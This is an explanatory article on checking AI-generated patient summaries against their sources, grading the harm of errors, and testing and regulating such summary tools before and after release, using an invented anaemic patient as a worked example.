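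For each lab value, the clinician finds the row in the lab report and compares the test name, number, unit and collection date with the summary. For each drug, she looks for the latest decision to start, stop or change it, then asks what the patient actually takes. She also checks dates that look precise, because dates in the future were one of the three main types of error in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026), along with invented values and tasks with the wrong status.

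Ashoo separates three questions about an AI answer: whether the source contains the claim, whether the model interpreted the source correctly, and whether the conclusion follows for this patient. The claim that the invented patient is getting fitter fails only the third question, because the heart rates behind it are correct. So when a summary links two types of data, the clinician also checks the dates, other possible explanations and the evidence from both sources.

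Small changes in wording can also turn a patient's guess into a finding. *Generative AI for Establishing the Chief Complaint* gives the example of "I think this is anxiety" becoming "Symptoms caused by anxiety". The clinician should compare such sentences with the original words. She should also check whether any sentences in the summary contradict each other. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol for AI-written discharge documents, includes an error form with a separate category for contradictions.

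Links to the sources make the audit faster, and the developers of the cancer summaries now attach the underlying data to each one. There is less evidence that links change which errors clinicians catch. The closest large experiment tested explanations rather than links. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues showed 457 US clinicians biased AI predictions about patients with acute respiratory failure, and diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3 points to 61.7%. When the clinicians could also see which parts of the chest X-ray the model had used, accuracy was 63.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

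### Looking for what is missing

A link starts from a sentence in the summary, so it can't lead to a fact that the summary leaves out. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) collected comments from ten physicians on 147 summaries of real patients' notes. The physicians reported missing information 46 times and fabricated or wrong information 5 times. One summary didn't mention that a patient was having tests for a kidney transplant, although this was in one of the notes it covered. Some summaries got a positive overall rating from the same physician who criticised them in written comments, so a positive rating is weak evidence that nothing is missing.

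Another 27 comments concerned the tool's length limit, which in one case let it read only two notes. The tool used GPT-4 from March 2023, and newer models can read far more. But an expired portal connection still leaves records out of a summary, so the clinician should check which documents the summary covers and the date of the newest one.

Published omission rates differ enormously, partly because researchers count different things. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, found omissions at a rate of 3.45% and fabrications at 1.47%, counted by sentence. In another study, GPT-4 left relevant information out of 47% of its summaries of 100 emergency notes. These figures are closer than they look. If each of 20 important sentences has a 3.45% chance of going missing, the chance of losing at least one is:

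1 − (1 − 0.0345)²⁰ ≈ 0.50

*CARE* uses a second model to help reviewers by marking source sentences that look important and are probably missing from the summary, and summary sentences that look unsupported. In 75 reviews, the marks raised the share of omissions found from 50.4% to 79.0% without making the reviews longer. Clinicians themselves detected 60.3% with the marks, so they apparently passed over many of the marked sentences. The three reviewers were co-authors of the paper.

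Perhaps more importantly, unaided clinicians missed about half of the omissions even though they knew they were reviewing a summary. That is the break-even point in the calculation above, although many of those omissions were surely less serious than anaemia.

*CARE*'s marks are less useful on long records, where clinicians need them most. For one set of hospital discharge summaries, the sources averaged about 359 sentences and the tool marked 236 of them, so a clinician who read every marked sentence would reread about two-thirds of the record.

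### Grading the harm

The clinician grades each error by the harm it could cause, because a simple count treats a misspelt drug name and a missed cancer warning alike. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians graded errors in 356 AI-drafted notes from 0 to 5, according to the harm that could follow if nobody corrected them. It helps to grade the likelihood of harm separately, as Heydari and colleagues did, because a severe harm may be very unlikely.

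One workable scale has three levels of severity. Mild harm means worry, or an unnecessary visit or test. Moderate harm needs treatment, perhaps in hospital, but the patient recovers. Severe harm is permanent injury or death. To rate likelihood, the clinician assumes the reader believes the summary and estimates how often that belief would lead to the harm. "Unlikely" could mean below 1%, "possible" 1% to 10%, and "likely" above 10%.

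| Severity | Unlikely | Possible | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Low | Low | Medium |
| Moderate | Low | Medium | High |
| Severe | High | High | High |

The table grades every severe harm as high, even if it is unlikely. Multiplying severity by likelihood, each scored from 1 to 3, would be simpler, but it would give an unlikely death the same score as a likely bout of worry.

A clinician can accept a summary that has no errors and correct one whose errors she can fix sentence by sentence. She should reject a summary if its main message is wrong, or if its errors make her doubt that the software processed the sources correctly.

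### A complete audit

Suppose the invented patient's doctor receives this summary in early October:

1. Your watch recorded your heart rate and steps from 1 July to 28 September 2026.
2. Your resting heart rate averaged 71 beats per minute up to 29 August and 58 from 30 August.
3. Your heart rate fell because you are getting fitter.
4. Your recorded steps fell from 7,800 to 5,100 a day.
5. Your current medicines are metoprolol 25 mg twice daily, started on 30 August for palpitations, and ibuprofen.
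6. Your September blood glucose was 104 mmol/L, about the same as in January.
7. Your HbA1c of 6.4% shows that you are close to developing diabetes.
8. Please bring this summary to your next routine appointment.

Sentences 1, 2 and 4 match the watch data. The audit finds four errors in the text and one omission.

| Sentence | Source | Error type | Harm grade | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | September lab report: haemoglobin 9.8 g/dL, ferritin 6 ng/mL. January report: haemoglobin 128 g/L | Omission | High (severe, possible) | Put the anaemia first, with the fall since January and advice to contact a doctor this week |
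| 3 | 30 August note: metoprolol started. Watch: sudden drop that day, and fewer steps | False link | Medium (moderate, possible) | Attribute the drop to metoprolol, as "very likely" |
| 5 | February note: ibuprofen stopped. 30 August note: copied drug list | Temporal error | Medium (moderate, possible) | Remove ibuprofen from the current medicines and ask whether she takes it |
| 6 | September lab report: 104 mg/dL | Extraction error (unit) | Low (mild, possible) | 104 mg/dL, or about 5.8 mmol/L |
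| 7 | September lab report: HbA1c 6.4%, ferritin 6 ng/mL | Overconfident statement | Medium (mild, likely) | Explain that low iron can distort the result, and suggest a fasting glucose test |

The grades are judgments, and another clinician might set some of them a step higher or lower. The false link gets "moderate" because a woman with untreated anaemia and unexplained palpitations could take it as encouragement to train harder. Listing ibuprofen could lead her to restart it while she may be bleeding.

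The doctor should reject this summary. It describes a woman who is getting fitter but should watch her blood sugar, when her record shows she needs tests for a possible bleed. Editing the existing sentences won't fix that. The glucose and HbA1c results come from the same September report as the missing haemoglobin, so the software had at least part of that report. The doctor should therefore also check whether it misread other lines.

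### Why the anaemia outweighs the other errors

To compare the errors on one scale, we can give mild, moderate and severe harm assumed weights of 1, 10 and 100. An error's expected harm is its weight multiplied by a rough probability. All the probabilities are also assumptions.

| Error | Weight | Chance of harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing anaemia | 100 | 2% | 2.0 |
| False link | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
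| Ibuprofen | 10 | 2% | 0.2 |
| HbA1c wording | 1 | 20% | 0.2 |
| Glucose unit | 1 | 5% | 0.05 |

The omission's expected harm is about three times that of the other four errors combined. If its probability were 0.3% instead of 2%, it would still be the worst single error, and above 0.65% it would outweigh the other four together. The 2% allows for the possibility that she doesn't have cancer and that whoever ordered the blood test is already acting on it.

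The visible errors are also easier to catch than the missing haemoglobin result. Any doctor should question a glucose of 104 mmol/L, and the patient can say whether she still takes ibuprofen, but nothing in the summary's eight sentences would lead a reader to check the haemoglobin. The last sentence is harmless by itself, but with that result left out, it amounts to advice to wait for a routine appointment.

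Fixing only the four visible errors could make the summary more dangerous. Every sentence would then be accurate, and the next reader might trust the summary more because a doctor had corrected it.

### Whether checking uses up the time saved

A careful audit is slow. Heydari's clinicians needed about 15 minutes to rate one summary, though rating isn't quite the same as auditing. By comparison, Kahl and colleagues cite an analysis of 100 million visits in which US physicians spent just over five minutes reviewing each chart. For a record as short as the invented patient's, reading the sources is almost certainly quicker than auditing a summary of them.

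*Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that drafts reports for patients from drug lists, device trends and short conversations. It places charts beside the text they support, which is meant to make checking faster. Three physicians reviewed 24 drafts and changed about 8% of the content. They raised one minor safety concern and no serious ones.

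The three physicians still felt that the drafts saved them no time. On a scale where 5 meant their usual practice, they rated the drafts 4.79 for time and effort saved and 5.08 for how easily they could find information. They still checked everything because they remained responsible for the result. These ratings are impressions from only three people, not timings, but the explanation is believable. Even if a draft is right 92% of the time, a physician has to read all of it to find the errors.

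Health professionals responded more favorably in *Exploring AI-Augmented Sensemaking of Patient-Generated Health Data* (Pakianathan, Islambouli and colleagues, 2026). Sixteen professionals in cardiac care reviewed a year of synthetic activity, sleep, sedentary time and blood pressure data, with and without summaries. Fifteen found the summaries valuable, and six mentioned saving time or effort. Workload scores were slightly lower with summaries (24.5 against 27.4), but the difference was not statistically significant.

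Many participants read the summary first and then looked at particular charts. One said "my eyes would be more focused on confirming it". This is efficient when the summary is right, and the averages in these summaries differed from the true values by only about 4%. But a reader who checks this way could miss something the summary left out. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so we can't tell from the study how many the participants would have caught.

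There is better evidence that models can make specialists think again. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists commented on the AI's help in 41 of 107 cases, crediting it with saving time and making them reconsider their first assessments. They also recorded fabrications or similar errors in eight cases, including imaging findings that weren't in the reports. The model often corrected these when a cardiologist challenged it. Challenging a doubtful claim is therefore worthwhile, but the clinician should ask for the source rather than accept the new answer. A model that copies a physician's diagnoses may also agree when the physician is wrong.

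Summaries could help most with long records, where a model can find something like Morgan Gleason's old biopsy report. But nobody can fully audit a summary of an 800-page record during a clinic. Full audits are practical mostly for short records, where a summary is least needed. For long records, it is sensible to use the summary as a search tool. The clinician opens the passages it points to and doesn't assume a problem is absent because the summary doesn't mention it.

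### A shorter audit for a ten-minute visit

In a ten-minute visit, a clinician can perhaps spare three minutes to audit the summary. The clinician should spend the first minute on the sources, even if that leaves most of the summary unchecked.

| Minute | What to check | What it should catch in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The newest lab report and the latest note, with the summary closed | The missing anaemia |
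| 2 | The drug list, read aloud to the patient | Ibuprofen |
| 3 | Any claim in the summary that would change today's plan | The glucose unit and perhaps the HbA1c claim |

This version skips the older results, most dates, the wording and any link that doesn't affect the day's decisions. The clinician would probably miss the false claim about fitness, and might miss the size of the fall in haemoglobin unless they also open the January report. They would almost certainly miss an important finding in an old note.

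A clinician who has done only this much shouldn't sign the summary as reviewed or paste it into the chart. She can record only the facts she verified. If she finds something like a haemoglobin of 9.8 in the first minute, she should stop the audit and spend the remaining time on that finding.

### When the patient brings the summary

Many patients will arrive with a summary on a phone or printout, made from records that the clinician can't open. Xie and colleagues propose that the clinician first establish which product made the summary, what data it used, what dates it covers and how uncertain its claims are. The amount of checking would depend on the risk, with little needed for a list of questions for the visit and much more for advice about a drug or diagnosis. Nobody has yet tested this framework in a clinic.

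A patient who connected her records to a chatbot can usually log in to the same portal during the visit and show the original lab report. The clinician should ask to see the whole report, not just the line the summary mentions.

If the clinician can't get the sources, an alarming claim is still worth a quick check, such as repeating a blood test, because it may be true. She shouldn't skip a test that the patient's symptoms would otherwise justify because the summary contains a reassuring claim. She can also record that she hasn't seen the sources, so that a later reader doesn't assume somebody confirmed the summary's drug list.

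A patient's confidence in a summary doesn't help a clinician much in auditing it, because people without medical training can't be expected to notice a missing result. Han (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, had parents and paediatric cardiologists rate summaries of 50 intensive-care notes on a scale from 1 to 4. Parents' average scores for helpfulness were between 3.25 and 3.36, while the cardiologists gave 2.97 for helpfulness and 3.04 for completeness. The parents weren't wrong to find the summaries helpful, though, and a clinician who dismisses one outright may lose a useful account of what worries the patient.

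If the invented patient brought her eight-sentence summary to a doctor who couldn't see the September report, the doctor would still have some clues. A glucose of 104 mmol/L is almost certainly a unit error, and an HbA1c result means that a laboratory tested her blood, probably for other things too. Her palpitations and reduced walking alone would be good reason to order a blood count, which would show the anaemia that the summary left out.

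## Testing a system before release and watching it afterwards

A doctor who audits the invented patient's summary can discover that it leaves out her anaemia, but can't tell from one summary whether the software makes that mistake once in ten times or once in ten thousand. Estimating how often it happens requires many summaries, and the choice of records matters as much as their number.

### Choosing the records

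Part of the test should use consecutive records from the people the product is meant for. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends consecutive cases because real patients often have unclear illnesses, while hand-picked cases tend to resemble textbook examples. The developer should also collect a separate set of hard cases.

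| Hard case | Example | What a good summary does |
|---|---|---|
| Poor scan | A creased photo with faint decimal points | Gives the right value or asks the user to check it |
| Missing data | A portal connection that expired before the latest blood test | States the date of the newest record |
| Conflicting sources | A drug stopped in one note and listed in a later one | Reports the conflict and asks the patient |
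| Rare urgent finding | A haemoglobin of 6.5 g/dL among 40 normal results | Puts it first and says how soon to act |
| Nothing wrong | A healthy person with small ups and downs | Doesn't invent a problem |

Each test record should stop at the date of the summary. If the invented patient's summary is dated 31 August, the file must not include the September blood results, or the model will look better at explaining palpitations than it is. McKinney and colleagues also warn against testing on published case reports, which the model may have seen in training, and against testing at a single hospital. They recommend planning to break results down by age, sex, race and ethnicity, because a good average can hide poor results for one group.

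### Setting the rules before seeing the results

The developer should write down the error types, the severity levels and the pass mark before anyone reads a summary. Otherwise, reviewers may be tempted to dismiss an awkward error as minor. Winslow, Shreibati and colleagues (2025) note in *A Principle-based Framework for the Development and Evaluation of Large Language Models* that raters' criteria often drift once they start work.

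Testers should keep the model version and prompt fixed throughout the test and run each record several times. At least two clinicians who didn't build the system should score each summary separately.

Many published studies are less rigorous than this. Yang and Ko's *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* reviewed 71 studies in which people judged health answers from language models. Panels generally had five or fewer members, and researchers often made up their own rubrics, so the results are hard to compare.

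The test should include summaries that clinicians write from the same records, in the same format and with a realistic amount of time. Without this comparison, nobody knows whether a 2% rate of severe errors is better or worse than current practice. The raters shouldn't know whether a clinician or the AI system wrote each summary.

### What the CREOLA study found

Asgari and colleagues built CREOLA, a platform on which doctors compare a note, sentence by sentence, with its source. They tested 18 configurations, mostly different prompts and processing steps for GPT-4, each on 25 consultation transcripts. Two doctors checked every note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

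The study covered notes of single consultations, most of them mock. It included no lab PDFs, watch data or summaries of whole records.

Asgari and colleagues use "hallucination" for any statement that the transcript doesn't support, and divide hallucinations into four classes:

- **Fabrication (43%):** the note contains information that nobody mentioned.
- **Negation (30%):** the note denies a relevant fact.
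- **Contextual (17%):** the note mixes up unrelated topics.
- **Causality (10%):** the note supplies a cause that nobody stated.

They sort omissions by whether the missing information concerns the current problem, the patient's history, or the explanation and plan. They call an error of any class "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the diagnosis or treatment.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
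|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Errors | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 | 286 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

The two percentages have different denominators, so comparing them directly is misleading. The omission rate is a share of everything said in the consultation, much of which doesn't belong in a note. The share of important facts left out was therefore probably higher than 3.45%.

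Asgari and colleagues stress that 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. But the notes had over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, so a developer who worked only on hallucinations would leave most of the major errors in place.

The researchers combined the likelihood of each major error with the severity of its consequences. Their severity scale accounts for how many people an error could hurt, so one death is "major" and several are "catastrophic". This scale suits software because misreading one laboratory's report layout can affect all of that laboratory's patients.

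Small design changes had large effects on error counts. A revised prompt cut major omissions from 24 to 10 and major hallucinations from 4 to 1. Making the model extract a list of facts before it wrote the note raised major omissions from 24 to 47 and major hallucinations from 4 to 25, compared with the unrevised prompt.

This raises doubts about building a dated list of drugs and diagnoses before writing a summary. That approach may still work, since GPT-4 is an old model and ordinary code can do the sorting, but a developer needs to test it.

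The configuration that did best on omissions had no major omissions in its 25 notes. This result probably overstates the system's performance, because the team had improved its prompts over repeated rounds on the same kind of material. A final test needs records that nobody used during development.

According to the paper's abstract, the model's rate of major errors was lower than published rates for human note-taking. In the paper's own comparison, however, clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations but fewer omissions than the model's. All the authors worked for Tortus AI, whose product used the study's starting prompts.

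### From sentences to summaries

An error rate of 1.47% sounds low until it applies to a whole summary. If errors in different sentences are independent, the chance of at least one hallucination in 40 sentences is:

1 − (1 − 0.0147)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45

Major hallucinations alone occur in about 0.65% of sentences, which gives a roughly 23% chance that a summary contains at least one. Errors in real summaries probably cluster, because one misread date can make several sentences wrong. If errors always came in groups of three, the 45% would fall to about 18%, although each affected summary would be worse. A system's report should therefore give both the share of summaries with a severe error and the rate per sentence.

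### How many summaries are enough

Suppose clinicians read *n* summaries and find no severe errors. The highest true error rate that would still give such a clean result 5% of the time is:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 ÷ *n* once *n* is 30 or more

| Summaries read, with no severe error | The true rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

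Google's test with clinicians included 30 people. If a test of 30 summaries finds no severe errors, the true rate could still be as high as one in ten. A test of 300 with no severe errors can't rule out a rate of one in 100, which would affect 10,000 people if a million used the product. Generating ten summaries from each of 30 records doesn't solve this, because the 300 summaries still describe only 30 patients.

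The first row shows why a developer has to collect urgent cases deliberately. If 1% of records contain an urgent finding, 300 random records include about three. A system could handle all three correctly and still miss more than half of urgent findings in general use. With 100 urgent cases and no misses, the upper limit on the miss rate falls to 3%.

Results from a set like this need reweighting before anyone quotes an overall rate. Say the system makes severe errors in 5 of 100 urgent cases and 3 of 300 ordinary ones. The pooled rate is 8 in 400, or 2%. If only 1% of real records are urgent, the expected rate in use is:

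0.01 × 5% + 0.99 × 1% ≈ 1.0%

Both this figure and the 5% belong in the report, since a patient with an urgent finding cares about the 5%.

### Two instruments for scoring summaries

The PDSQI-9 is a nine-part rubric for summaries of several clinical notes. Physicians judge whether the summary is accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible and succinct, and whether it cites its sources, draws the facts together and avoids stigmatising language. In *Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025), seven physicians made 779 evaluations of summaries that language models wrote from three to five notes per patient. Summaries of longer notes scored lower for thoroughness.

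Evaluating one summary took about 10 minutes, including reading the notes. Two physicians each scoring 300 summaries would therefore need about 100 hours in total, which is manageable for a large company but a serious burden for a single clinic.

The PDSQI-9 has no item about harm. A summary that leaves out anaemia would lose marks for thoroughness but could score well on the other eight items, so a release test also needs a severity grade for each error. The developers validated the PDSQI-9 only on clinical notes, so we don't know how well it works for scanned reports or watch data.

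Winslow and colleagues at Google developed the SHARP framework for evaluating consumer health tools. SHARP stands for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Clinical specialists judge possible harm and agreement with medical consensus. Raters without medical training don't judge safety, but they do judge whether an answer is helpful, relevant and personal, since they resemble the people who will use the tools.

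That division makes sense for patient-facing summaries. However, neither instrument has a dedicated question on whether a summary correctly links, for example, a new drug to a slower heart rate, so a developer would have to add one.

### How far raters agree

Raw agreement can be misleadingly high when severe errors are rare. Suppose two clinicians read 300 summaries and each marks 6 as containing a severe error, but only 3 summaries are marked by both. They give the same verdict on 294 summaries, or 98%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, is only 0.49.

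The PDSQI-9 study shows how much depends on the choice of statistic. Its headline figure is an intraclass correlation of 0.867, where 1 is perfect. That describes the average score of a panel. If *R* is the reliability of an average of *k* raters, a standard formula gives the reliability of one:

Single-rater reliability = *R* ÷ (*k* − (*k* − 1)*R*)

With the study's five main raters, 0.867 becomes about 0.57, close to the 0.575 the study reports for Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. Physicians agreed much more on whether a summary was succinct (alpha 0.663) than on whether it was thorough (0.421) or accurate (0.394).

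Even these values may overstate how well raters would agree when testing a nearly finished product. The researchers instructed some models to make mistakes so that the summaries would range from good to terrible, and raters agree more easily when the differences are large. A nearly finished product produces mostly decent summaries, which are harder to tell apart.

Winslow and colleagues found that detailed guidelines raised the median alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, from 0.05 to 0.75. In a separate comparison, raters with guidelines but no training reached only 0.22, while those who also practised on examples with immediate feedback reached 0.80. Guidelines alone gave 0.75 in one comparison and 0.22 in the other, which suggests that their benefit varies a lot with the questions and the raters.

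Some disagreement between clinicians is informative. If one marks a missing ferritin result as severe and another marks it as mild, averaging their grades hides the disagreement. They should discuss the case and perhaps rewrite the rubric before the next test.

### What autoraters can do

An autorater is far cheaper than a panel of physicians. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) gave several language models the notes, the summary and the PDSQI-9 rubric. The best, OpenAI's o3-mini, took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per evaluation. At that rate, evaluating 300 summaries would take under two hours and cost about $15.

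On 40 test summaries, o3-mini's scores had an intraclass correlation of 0.818 with the physicians' scores. This compares the median of seven runs with the median of seven physicians, so it doesn't show how closely a single run would match a single doctor. Letting several models discuss a summary didn't help. In one example, two of the models scored the organisation 5 out of 5 and this became the group's score, while the physicians' median was 3. On its own, o3-mini identified a misplaced event and also gave a 3.

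*Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* reports even closer agreement on answers to patients' questions about surgery. Its autorater and the physicians classified answers using the same four defined categories and agreed on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

The comparison by Sayres and colleagues is much less reassuring. On the 95 questions that clinicians also scored, answers based on the full notes received these average scores:

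| Measure | Autorater | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.95 | 0.49 |
| Overall harm (higher is safer) | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The autorater gave these answers a safety score of 1.00, the maximum, which means it detected practically nothing harmful in any of them. Clinicians did find harmful content in some, and the autorater would have passed those answers if it had been used to screen for harm.

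The autorater also rated these answers as significantly more helpful than those based on the basic record, but the clinicians' ratings showed no such difference. Clinicians marked the question about detecting abnormal results as irrelevant to about 60% of the answers, compared with 21% for the autorater.

The range of summary quality may explain much of the difference between these studies. Croxford and colleagues used the PDSQI-9 summaries, some of which were deliberately bad. Sayres and colleagues tested one fairly capable model, whose remaining mistakes were subtle. The autorater did worst in this second setting, which is closer to testing a system that is nearly ready for release.

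An autorater from the same model family as the system may also favour that system's output, so McKinney and colleagues advise using a different family. Croxford and colleagues didn't find this bias; GPT-4o gave its own summaries lower scores than Mixtral, a model from another company, gave them. Developers should measure the bias in their own setting.

A reasonable division of work would be:

| Task | Who does it |
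|---|---|
| Comparing numbers, units and dates with the extracted data | Ordinary code |
| Finding statements without support, or missing items from a clinician's list | Autorater, with clinicians checking a sample |
| Comparing a new version with the old one | Autorater first, then clinicians on every changed verdict about a serious error |
| Grading harm, deciding whether an omission matters, approving a release | Clinicians |

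Reviewers need to check a sample of the summaries the autorater passes as well as those it flags, because the dangerous mistakes are the ones it misses. Suppose 100 of 10,000 summaries contain a severe error, and the autorater flags 80 of them along with 5% of the rest. That leaves 20 severe errors among 9,425 unflagged summaries. A clinician who read 300 unflagged summaries at random would find none of those errors more than half the time.

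Planting known errors is more efficient. A developer can take 100 correct summaries, delete the most urgent finding from each, and count how many the autorater flags. If it flags only 60, it isn't reliable enough to screen for omissions. But an autorater can do well on planted errors and badly on natural ones, so clinicians still need to read some ordinary summaries.

### Watching the system after release

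A gradual release limits the damage from anything the tests missed. The system can first write summaries that nobody relies on while clinicians compare them with real records. It can then go to a small group before everyone gets it.

About 13,300 volunteers used Google's Fitbit Insights explorer, an experimental chatbot for wearable data, between October 2024 and February 2025. According to Winslow and colleagues, the trial revealed problems that earlier testing had not. Users complained that it couldn't analyse some of their data, told them obvious things and forgot earlier conversations.

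Those complaints helped improve the product, but users can only report what they notice. A company that judges safety by complaints will therefore hear about false alarms far more often than about false reassurance.

Other changes can break a system that passed its tests:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Model or prompt update | A new version drops findings the old one included | The fixed test set, run again before the update |
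| New laboratory layout | Software reads the interval as the result | Missing and implausible values, counted separately for each laboratory |
| New watch or watch software | Fitness estimates jump overnight | Average change in each measure among people who updated |
| New hospital connection | Notes arrive without dates | Share of entries with no date, by provider |

The counts have to be separate because a failure at one source may barely change the average. If a laboratory that supplies 2% of all reports changes its layout and every extraction from its reports fails, the overall failure rate rises by only about two percentage points.

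Winslow and colleagues suggest autoraters for routine monitoring and for regression testing, which means running old cases on a new version to see whether anything has got worse. In a small test set, a serious decline may not be statistically significant. Suppose the old version makes severe errors in 6 of 300 cases. The new version fixes 3 of these but makes severe errors in 9 other cases, which doubles the total to 12. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, gives a p-value of about 0.15, so a team that acted only on statistically significant changes would release the update. It would be better for a clinician to examine every new severe error, whatever the p-value.

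A company that sells a hospital access to a model may later replace that model. Contracts should require notice of such changes and, where possible, let the hospital keep using the old version until it has repeated its tests on the new one.

Clinicians should also regularly check a random sample of real summaries against the source records, with users' permission. Each complaint or incident report should keep the exact sources, model version and summary text, because running the model again may produce a different summary. If the cause is a fault that affects many summaries, such as misreading one laboratory's report layout, the company needs to find everyone affected, correct their summaries and tell them. It should also decide in advance which errors will make it switch a feature off.

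Public tracking of these systems' failures is limited. OECD's *ChatGPT Health Delivers Inaccurate and Alarmist Health Assessments from Apple Health Data* uses an AI-generated summary to record Geoffrey Fowler's experience as an AI incident. The entry relies on press coverage, so a missed blood result that never reaches a journalist won't be recorded this way.

### US rules

In the US, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges that intent partly by what the company claims. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes several kinds of software from the definition of a device, and three of these exclusions are relevant here.

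Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) explains that US medical device law excludes software that is unrelated to disease and intended solely to encourage a healthy lifestyle. On 6 January 2026, the FDA also widened its policy of not enforcing device rules for low-risk wellness products. Cooley's *FDA Opens Aperture for Wearables in Latest General Wellness Guidance* (2026) reports that the policy now covers non-invasive wearables that estimate measures such as blood pressure, blood glucose and heart-rate variability. The results must be for wellness only, pose no safety risk and not replace an FDA-authorised device.

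Storing, transferring or displaying laboratory results does not make software a medical device, unless its maker intends it to interpret or analyse them. Showing the patient a haemoglobin of 9.8 g/dL fits this exclusion, but explaining that she is anaemic and may be bleeding does not.

**Decision support for professionals.** To qualify, software has to meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns from a device that acquires signals, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes.
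2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) gives the full wording.

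The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on the same day in January. National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) reports that the agency will ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. According to JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, software that summarises patient data for doctors may fall outside device rules, but software for time-critical decisions remains a device.

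A summary of the invented patient's notes and lab values, written for their doctor with links to each source, could therefore qualify. Adding 90 days of heart rates makes this less certain, because the FDA could treat repeated sensor readings as a pattern.

The professional exclusion doesn't cover a summary written for the patient. CITI Program describes decision support for patients and caregivers as "generally device territory". If the summary interprets her blood test in terms of disease, the wellness and display exclusions don't cover it either. Going by the wording of the law, such a summary looks much more like a medical device than like a step counter.

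The FDA has shown little interest in treating general chatbots this way. Marty Makary, then the agency's commissioner, said of tools that simply provide information, like ChatGPT or Google, that "we're not going to outrun that lion" (Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026). He added that the agency would guard against major safety concerns. His remark described the agency's priorities but did not create a legal exemption, and a later commissioner could take another view.

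The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* points out that the FDA's wellness guidance doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products.

Marketing can still bring a product under device rules. In July 2025, the FDA sent a warning letter to WHOOP, a maker of fitness bands, over a feature that estimated blood pressure. National Law Review notes that the agency cited the company's use of the phrase "medical grade". The 2026 policy is less strict about such estimates, but the letter helps explain why companies state so firmly that their health chatbots don't diagnose.

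The result is odd. Doctors get software that must let them check it, while patients, who need that help more, get no such guarantee.

### EU and UK rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) also defines a medical device by its intended purpose, which includes what the company says in its advertising. The regulation's introduction excludes general-purpose software and software for lifestyle and well-being. A company could argue that a chatbot is general-purpose, but that argument is weaker for a dedicated feature that connects to medical records and explains abnormal results.

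If the software is a device, Rule 11 of the regulation sets its risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa. It is class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health, and class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. All three classes require assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body. Since a missed bleed could delay a cancer diagnosis, software that produces a summary like the invented patient's could be classed well above IIa.

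The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, classes an AI medical device as high-risk if it needs this independent assessment. High-risk devices will face further duties on data, record-keeping and human oversight, but these did not yet apply to medical devices in early December 2026.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on older EU directives and don't contain Rule 11. Software that informs a decision without directly making a diagnosis can fall into class I, where manufacturers declare their own compliance. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, the UK regulator, has proposed putting more software into higher classes. Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules.

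Device status also determines who must report harm. In the US, manufacturers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused. The limit for most serious incidents is 15 days in the EU and, since June 2025, in Great Britain. If a summary tool registered as a device omitted a haemoglobin result and this led to serious harm, the company would have to investigate and report it. Device law would not require a company to report the same omission by a chatbot that falls outside the definition of a device.
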